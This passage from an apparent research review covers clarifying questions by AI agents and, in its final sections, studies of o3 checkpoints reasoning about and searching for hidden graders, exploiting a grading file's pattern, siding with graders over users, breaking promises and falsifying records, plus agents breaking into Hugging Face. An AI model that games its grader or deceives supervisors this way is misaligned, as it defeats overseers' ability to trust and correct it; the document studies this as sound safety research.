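| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

In MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal raised success by 0.38, and an answer after 70% of the usual actions did not raise it at all. In SWE-Bench Pro, an early answer raised success by 0.40, and even a very late one raised it by 0.25. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. The office tasks were so hard that the timing of the answer made no clear difference.

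Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound,

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If an answer at the start would raise success by 0.4 and half of the agent's actions have depended on a guess about the goal, the answer is now worth at most 0.2. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Code is fairly easy to rewrite, which may be why late answers still helped in SWE-Bench Pro.

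Answers about which data to use lost their value more gradually. In MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded at a rate of 0.46 when they received these answers after 10% of the usual actions and 0.36 when they received them at the halfway point, compared with 0.33 when they received no answer. Agents could find some of this information by exploring, but exploration is less likely to reveal which result the user wants. The samples are small. The goal results for MCP-Atlas come from 18 pairs of model and task, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 is one pair.

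To see when agents ask on their own, the researchers switched the question tool back on and ran three models for 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the session and Claude 50%. In MCP-Atlas, asking that late would lose most of the benefit.

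Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every session lacked some information, so there were no complete tasks for comparison. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't go with succeeding more often, although the models differ in many other ways. It's also unclear how much Gemini lost by not asking, because these sessions used the office tasks, in which an answer about the goal had made little difference even when it came early.

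### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Records of real use avoid the problem of simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

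Many of these pauses had little to do with an unclear goal. Only 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. In another 35%, Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which may concern the goal or only the method. It stopped to ask for diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, for passwords or other access in 12%, and for approval of an action in 11%. Claude classified the reasons because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

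Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude asks more often on more complex tasks, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also involve more decisions, so a fixed habit of asking at every major decision could produce the same increase. Anthropic also says that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

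We can't tell from the data how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't, because nobody compared its work with what each user intended. The interruptions are some evidence, though. Claude also classified the reasons for these, and the most common, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude Code. Some of these users were probably giving information that Claude Code could have asked for.

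## Training and prompting language models to ask

Language agents often act on an unclear goal when a question would have served the user better, probably partly because of how developers train language models. Researchers have tried to change this by rewarding models for useful questions, and by adding procedures for deciding when to ask that require no further training.

### Why common training discourages questions

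Developers usually train chat models on ratings from annotators, who read a conversation and pick the best of several possible next replies. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and the annotator never sees the better answer it might lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request.

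Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea on factual questions, many of which had more than one reasonable answer. They took three language models already taught to ask clarifying questions and trained each to prefer the clarifying questions that a standard reward model rated highest. The reward model had learned from more than 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The language models' F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are expected, changed by +2.4, +0.7 and −0.6 points. When the researchers instead chose clarifying questions by whether they led to the right answer, the scores rose by 5.0 to 6.9 points.

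Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which questions are useful, but this doesn't show that training on them makes models ask less. The evidence for that is only a correlation between training on human feedback and fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding from a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues.

Developers also train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as a program's tests. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* that benchmarks of this kind specify the task completely because otherwise the score would depend on how a model interprets the request as well as on how well it writes code. If training tasks are also fully specified, asking a question can only waste steps, because the task leaves nothing open and nobody is there to answer.

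Some results fit this explanation. Dai and colleagues tested fourteen models that did about equally well on shopping tasks with complete instructions but differed almost threefold in how well they identified what a user wanted when the request was vague. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was above "low". It seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out an answer rather than to decide whether to ask. But neither paper trained the same model both with and without somebody to ask, so the cause remains unproven.

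### Rewarding what a question leads to

Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may not mention being vegetarian. In 2024, Andukuri and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to find out such things:

1. GPT-4 reads a task and a description of a user, and writes a response that suits this user.
2. The model in training sees only the task. It holds ten conversations with another model that plays the user, each with up to three rounds of questions.
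3. The program keeps the conversation after which the original model gives GPT-4's response the highest probability.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model on the questions in these conversations, and on the responses that the current model writes after them.
5. It repeats the process with different tasks and users.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of new tasks. Much of this gain may come from using the answers better rather than from asking better questions. When the original model responded using the trained model's conversations, GPT-4 preferred those responses to the original model's usual ones only 57% of the time, and 50% after a third round. The model also could not learn when to ask, because the researchers decided how long each conversation lasted. When they fine-tuned it on questions alone, it lost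 the ability to respond and kept asking questions.

Zhang and colleagues scored a clarifying question by the answers the model gave after the user replied. Suppose three people ask the same question about football and expect three different answers. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. A clarifying question scores 1 if each person's reply leads the model to the answer that person expects. If both options scored the same, the researchers preferred the direct answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

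The models with the best F1 scores always asked one clarifying question. With Llama 2 as the base, this gave an F1 of 32.8, compared with about 21 for a model that never asked. A version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random. It was somewhat better than chance at recognising questions it could already answer correctly.

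Asking also helped with unambiguous questions, where training on later turns raised the score from 31.0 to 38.3. These questions have only one expected answer, so the reply can't clarify what the user meant. But the simulated user has access to the expected answer, and its reply may contain a hint, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the world rather than about the user's objective.

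### Rewarding questions that a judge likes

A grader can also score the question itself, so that training doesn't depend on the outcome. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to handle requests such as restaurant and hotel bookings, using about 25,000 synthetic dialogues with ambiguous requests. The model writes its reasoning in one marked field and its question in another. The reward is

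R_total = R_format + R_clarify.

R_format is 1 if both fields appear in the right order, with partial credit possible if one is missing. R_clarify is another language model's rating of the question on criteria that include relevance, clarity and specificity. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same conversation and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

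The trained model completed 46.2% of its tasks, compared with 25.6% for the same model with only a prompt. The average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, but turns include every kind of reply, so this doesn't measure how many questions the model asked. The judge may have added little, because a model trained with DPO to prefer successful dialogues with questions over failed ones without them completed 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

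Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not penalise needless questions and that this could lead to long or repetitive ones. The format reward even encourages the model to include a question every time. Late in training, the model reasoned that it should "confirm the user's current travel plans" to avoid mix-ups. The researchers interpret this as careful thinking, but a model that had learned to ask at every opportunity could write the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the dialogues, judged the questions and played the user in the main experiments, so the questions it favoured as a judge may also have suited it as a user.

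### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much the answer reveals about the user's goal. They add a small model, the clarifier, to an agent that handles requests from simulated shop and airline customers. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or lets the agent continue. Its reward for a question is

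R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

G is the text of the customer's true goal, and L is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P is the probability the clarifier gives to the goal.

Suppose a customer writes "I'd like to change my order" and could want a different size, a different colour, a new delivery address or a later delivery date. If all four are equally likely, the clarifier starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The table shows the expected information gain from truthful answers, without dividing by L.

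| Question | Probability of the true goal after the answer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to change your order?" | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| "Do you want a different size?" | 1 after "yes", 1/3 after "no" | 0.81 bits |
| "Is it about the item or the delivery?" | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "Which of these four changes do you want?" | 1 | 2 bits |

The question about size yields log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits if the customer says yes, which happens a quarter of the time, and log₂(⅓ ÷ ¼) = 0.42 bits otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or 0.81 bits. The question about size can therefore yield more than the question about item or delivery in a single conversation, but it yields less on average.

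The clarifier earns a reward of 0 if it doesn't ask. A needless question can earn a negative reward, because irrelevant text in the conversation can make the true goal look less likely. The reward can therefore discourage needless questions even without a separate penalty for asking.

Deng and colleagues used DAPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on shop tasks. The table shows how often an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded with each clarifier.

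| Clarifier | Shop tasks | Airline tasks | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained with a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent knows the full goal | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

The agent failed at least 80% of the time even when it was given the full goal, so better questions could fix only a few of its failures. With 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the information-gain clarifier's improvement amounts to about two tasks in each set. The results with other agents are stronger evidence. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with only 0.3 extra steps per task, and every agent improved on both kinds of task. The clarifier trained with a judge did equally well on shop tasks but made the agent worse on airline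 tasks, which suggests it had learned to ask questions that look good rather than questions that get the information the agent needed.

Dai and colleagues reward a model for identifying the right task. In their shopping test, a user who wants a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before it commits. It also ranks 15 candidate products in a separate conversation, and its reward is

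α · r − λ · T,

where r runs from 1 if the right product is ranked first to 0 if it is last, and T is the number of turns. For evaluation they set α to 1.5 and λ to 0.02, so moving the right product up one place is worth about five turns. They used the same formula with different settings for training.

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the right product first for 15.2% of vague requests. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 19.6% and reinforcement learning to 23.6%. Conversations also shortened, from an average of 8.9 turns to 7.2 after fine-tuning and 7.9 after reinforcement learning. The share of conversations in which the model was confident and wrong changed more, falling from 53.0% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning. The untrained model became more certain over a conversation than the trained ones did, but it often settled on the wrong product. Deng and colleagues' formula rewards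 the model only for raising the probability of the true goal, whereas a reward for certainty alone would have encouraged this error.

Both rewards require the true goal during training, which the designers know for simulated users but wouldn't know for real ones.

### Deciding when to ask without retraining

A program can also calculate, while the model is in use, whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces one such method, REVOIR, and tests it on ambiguous factual questions and household tasks. For a factual question, REVOIR has a language model list five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The model then proposes five clarifying questions, simulates the user's answer under each meaning, and estimates how good its response would be afterwards. REVOIR subtracts a penalty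 for long messages the user would have to read or write, and asks only if the best question is worth more than responding now.

The household tasks involve cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Part of this lead came from descriptions of other users in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied 49.5%, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. REVOIR also used the benchmark's own scoring rule to evaluate its plans against the preferences it had inferred, and a deployed assistant usually has no such rule.

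On the factual questions, REVOIR mainly saved the user time by asking fewer questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and a tight word limit, it scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness after an average of 1.9 questions. The same model with an ordinary prompt scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions and used a quarter as many tokens. A version of REVOIR that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions but did not match REVOIR's best score. The paper's adaptation of the fine-tuned asker scored about 0.45, below the base model's 0.49 when answering directly.

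REVOIR also asked fewer questions when they were worth less. With a looser word limit, it asked an average of 5.2 questions when its answer would end the conversation. When the user could correct the answer afterwards, it asked 2.4 and received 1.2 corrections. With the ordinary prompt, the model asked slightly more questions when corrections were possible. A fixed habit of asking can't explain REVOIR's change, but the change comes from a calculation the designers built around the model, not from anything the model learned.

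Sometimes the best response to an ambiguous question covers several meanings. When the researchers asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat all the methods that asked questions, although the scoring didn't penalise long answers.

A much simpler approach is to have the model report its uncertainty about the request separately. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to score their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open at each step. If the second score was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification. The CoinRun agents that asked for help when unsure of their next move had no separate measure of their uncertainty about the goal.

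Matsnev made about half of the tasks incomplete and measured how well asking identified them. For household tasks, the average F1 score of five models rose from 0.39 with a single confidence number to 0.68 with two. An agent that asks about every task scores 0.67 when half are incomplete, so 0.68 is little better than always asking. For shopping tasks, the average was only 0.46. Scores also differed widely between models. The table gives four examples, with the rates for complete tasks calculated from Matsnev's figures for precision, recall and accuracy.

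| Model | Tasks | Asked when the task was incomplete | Asked when it was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Household | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | Household | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | Shopping | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Shopping | 26% | 84% |

The same instruction made GPT-5.1 ask selectively and DeepSeek ask about most household tasks. GPT-OSS asked mostly when a shopping request was already complete. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 36.2% to 45.7%, while DeepSeek's fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Average success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and thinks assessing the request takes up reasoning the agent needs for the task.

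### Users who always know the answer

All the training methods described here use simulated users who know the goal and answer truthfully. Training only with such users gives a model no incentive to check whether an answer is mistaken, or to notice that the user hasn't decided on a goal.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that if the user revealed the goal in response to any question, the clarifier could earn a high reward without learning to ask good ones. They therefore trained it with a stricter user, who gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions. This prevents the clarifier from earning reward by asking just anything, but it may also discourage good open questions. For example, the strict user might treat "What would you like to change?" as too general, though a real customer would probably answer it in full.

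Dai and colleagues compared their simulated user with people. With three models as assistants, the right product came first in 40.9% of conversations with people and 42.0% of those with the simulated user. But these people already knew what they were supposed to want, so the comparison doesn't cover users who are still making up their minds. Changing how the simulated user's intentions developed during a conversation also substantially affected the scores.

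The REVOIR experiments included users who sometimes replied with something like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR kept most of its advantage when this happened 20% of the time. As such replies became more common, the agents that relied on ordinary prompts gave noticeably worse answers, while REVOIR's stayed about as good, even though it had not been told to expect inattentive users.

### What carries over to new tasks and users

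A model that has learned to resolve uncertainty about goals should also ask well in situations unlike those it trained on. The training studies vary widely in how thoroughly they test this.

| Study | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | Tasks, users and the model playing the user | Preferred on 72% of tasks with the training partner, and at most 65% and 62% with two others |
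| Zhang and colleagues | Questions from the same kind of dataset | Better answers with all three base models |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Little: training and testing drew on the same part of one dataset | 46.2% success |
| Deng and colleagues | Airline tasks, after training on shop tasks | Success up 5.4 points on average across five agents |
| Dai and colleagues | More specific shopping requests, after training on vague ones | 22.5% after fine-tuning and 27.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 26.6% before |

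SpeakRL's result is the most likely to reflect a format learned for one benchmark, since training rewards that format and the test uses the same material. The airline result is the best evidence for a more general skill because the airline tasks have different tools and kinds of conversation from the shop tasks, although both come from the same benchmark and use the same kind of simulated customer. The skill STaR-GATE taught worked with new users, but it was asking useful questions when told to, rather than recognising when a question was needed.

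Dai and colleagues' training helped with vague requests but made no clear difference with more specific ones, although that test covered only five products. People who took the assistant's place in the same test identified the right product 48.0% of the time. When 14 language models read these people's conversations instead of holding their own, their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%, which suggests the models could work out what the user wanted once someone else had asked the questions.

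## Language models that look for how they are scored

When developers train a language model on automatically checked tasks, a grader scores its work and there is usually no user to question. Knowing what the grader checks can raise the model's score, so training may favour models that try to find out. The most detailed evidence comes from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied several checkpoints of o3, or versions saved during training. These checkpoints come from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training, so they can behave quite differently from the released model.

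### Reasoning about an unseen grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in front of it. In one test, the model keeps records and faces pressure to falsify readings above a required limit. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about whether a language model would score how believable its answer was, and whether the score depended on certain keywords.

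Metagaming became more common during capabilities training, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind, statements by the model that it is being tested for alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the record-keeping test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. More recent models also metagamed more as their training went on.

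In another test, the model fills in a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy. Over training, it considered a growing range of hypotheses about what the test rewarded, as an agent unsure of its reward function might. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that it also increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expected advanced agents to run experiments to find out what their reward depends on, and this search is a mild version of that behavior.

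In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training. There was no such increase when they told it that a low score would block deployment. The model therefore seems to reason about evaluation more when doing so could affect its choice, not simply out of habit. But the comparison changes the model's incentives rather than how unclear its objective is, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about the reward prompts the reasoning.

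### How often models look for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on some tests, the checkpoints opened the grading program or ran searches to find it in up to a third of samples. Both early and late checkpoints did this. The researchers designed these tests to bring out reward-seeking, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

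Some checkpoints also used what they found. One found that a hidden grading file checked for a particular pattern of code, and added the pattern although it had nothing to do with the task. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking. Across their tests of reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned the grader in 30–32% of samples and took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. Counting only what models write about their graders would therefore miss some of the behaviour.

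Models other than o3 have also looked for information about how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to get information about a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys.

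The effect of safety training on metagaming varied widely between tests. The table compares the last o3 checkpoint from capabilities training with the model OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
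| High score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The fall in the record-keeping test could mean the model learned to be honest for the right reasons, or that it still considered the grader but stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

Metagaming is rare in real use. It appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of recent conversations within OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. These figures are probably too low, because they count only written reasoning that an automatic check flagged and a person confirmed, but they are still far below the rates in the tests. One plausible reason is that most conversations don't look like tasks that somebody will score.

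### A scoring hint against an instruction

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, describes a simple task in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. The user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

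The model didn't have to look for the hint, so the task tests how it uses evidence about its score. The request was clear, so it is hard to argue that the model followed the hint to learn what the user wanted. It might still have taken the hint as a correction to the request. But in similar tests by members of the same team, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt made clear that this was unwanted. It did so more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, although the wording of the instructions had a large effect.

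A weakness of tasks like this is that a capable model may recognise the conflict between grader and user as a test and act on what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues quote one model whose answer looked loyal to the user, but whose stated reason for siding with users was that graders would reward it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training instead of putting the information in the prompt. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader has a certain preference. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on that information, so the model being trained has no behaviour to copy.

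The grader's preference alone isn't enough for a clear test. If a model learns that the grader rewards double quotation marks and starts using them, it may want a higher score, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The documents therefore give someone else the opposite preference:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on documents in which the grader, G, prefers a feature f and another party, D, prefers its opposite, ¬f.
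3. They train the other copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure R, the share of answers with feature f.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

Suppose one copy of a household robot believes that the plate counter rewards blue plates and that its owner prefers white ones, while another copy believes the reverse. If the first uses blue plates at 80% of dinners and the second at 30%, subtracting the second rate from the first gives a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap is positive because the robot tends to use the plates it believes the counter rewards. It would be negative if the robot followed its owner's preference instead.

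The researchers began with three coding style choices, including single or double quotation marks, and tested whether the model would follow the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 kinds of coding task. On average across the tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader over each of the other three during training. The differences among those three changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents about what anyone prefers. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises.

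They then tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but can't finish its work without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column gives the gap between the two rates in log-odds, calculated here with logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). Højmark and colleagues use this scale for coding style because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

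| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the work finished | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly changed its behavior when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. The model then usually kept its promise. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

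These experiments measure how a model uses evidence about its grader, not whether it looks for any, because the researchers supply the belief themselves. Beliefs about the grader changed the late checkpoint's choices far more than the early one's, so the late checkpoint had more use for information about its grader. The experiments don't test whether it would give up anything to get that information.

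### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader.

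They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. In one version of gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on one matter of style. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the kinds of cheating the models had learned, so these results suggest a broader tendency to follow the grader.

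The rise over training was found in a single run of a single family of models and may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, and the documents may also not have worked as well on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor.

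### Reading the grader to learn what the user wants

A model that looks for its grader may only be trying to learn what it was meant to do. In programming, the tests are often the most exact description of what a program should do, and careful engineers read them. Language agents often act on an unclear goal without asking the user about it, and an agent with nobody to ask may have no better evidence than the tests. *Inverse Reward Design* treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and an agent could treat tests the same way.

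Models do make inferences of this kind. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues took the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents that described only EU law's preference. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and changed its code accordingly. They call this belief transfer, and because of it they later gave the leadership and EU law opposite preferences.

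Experimenters could use the same idea to study searching. The table lists four changes they could make to a task and the behavior expected under each motive.

| Change to the task | A model that wants to know what the user wants | A model that wants a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The user states every requirement | Has little reason to look for the grader | Still looks if the grader might check something else |
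| The user is available to answer questions | Asks the user | May ask, but still looks for the grader |
| The model learns that the grader contradicts the user | Does what the user wants and may report the fault | Does what the grader rewards |
| The model believes nobody will score its work, but old tests remain | Still reads the tests if the request is unclear | Has little reason to read them |

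The experiments with o3 mainly cover the third change, where the late checkpoints often sided with the grader. The model that added irrelevant code to satisfy a grading file fits the same explanation, since it is hard to see why a user would want that code. The search rates are more ambiguous, because a checkpoint that opens a grading program in a third of samples might be looking for how to score well in some and for the user's requirements in others. To separate these cases, researchers would have to make the request clearer and see whether the searching stops.

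Such an experiment would work only if the model believed what it was told. A model that suspects it is being tested may ask the user a question because it expects a grader to reward asking, much like the model that sided with users to score well with its graders.

### Habits, or pursuit of the score

Critics have objected to the concept of metagaming. They argue that a capable model will naturally consider who wrote a prompt and why, and that it is unfair to count its guesses about a test as a failing if the test's author never says which considerations are off limits. The researchers reply that they don't consider metagaming harmful in itself. They concede that the concept is loose, but think there is a meaningful difference between working on a task and reasoning about monitors and rewards that the task never mentions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful cheating stayed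 very rare in o3's training tasks over this period, and that they never saw the model adopt a malicious persona.

A more serious objection for this topic is that the models may have learned habits that once earned reward. Critics point out that some bad habits persist after they stop being useful, and that the same models rarely cheat in some people's everyday use. An agent that pursued reward flexibly should drop a habit that no longer earned reward. If the critics are right, a model may open a grading file, as Gopher may have asked about the value of 6, because it has often done so before.

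The researchers reply that fixed habits can't fully explain the results of the contrastive experiments, because two copies of the same checkpoint behave differently when their beliefs about the grader differ. They also say that cheating occurs in ordinary programming work. At least one prominent critic accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but argues that they do so only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues hold a similar view, since they define reward-seeking for a particular kind of input rather than for a model as a whole. There is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader guide the behaviour of o3's late checkpoints on short coding tasks. The evidence that they search deliberately is weaker, because a model could learn the habit of opening a file without wanting the information in it.

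### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model can pick up a trait that its designers never meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

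where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the trait and the reward go together. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These earn 0.6 on average, and the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the share rises by about 0.03, to 23%. If the rewards stay the same, it reaches 61% after ten rounds.

Training can change how common a trait is even if the grader doesn't score the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer.

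Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, a habit that suits that kind can increase reward on all 1,000. If there are ten tasks of each of 100 kinds, a habit that suits only one kind can increase reward on just ten tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can still increase it on all 1,000.

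In the toy model, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each time the starting probability falls by a given factor, the variety of tasks has to grow by a roughly constant factor.

Agents trained on varied rewards in meta-reinforcement learning also learned to test which actions earned reward, but they could see their reward. A language model often can't see its score while it works, so it has to infer from the task how it will be scored, or find the grader and read it.

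Varied training tasks also help prevent other unintended goals. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, for example, taught agents to pursue it. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety may not prevent reward-seeking. Adding tasks can expose a model that has learned the wrong habit, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on those tasks too. If the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, training will even favour that model over one that does what the user asked.
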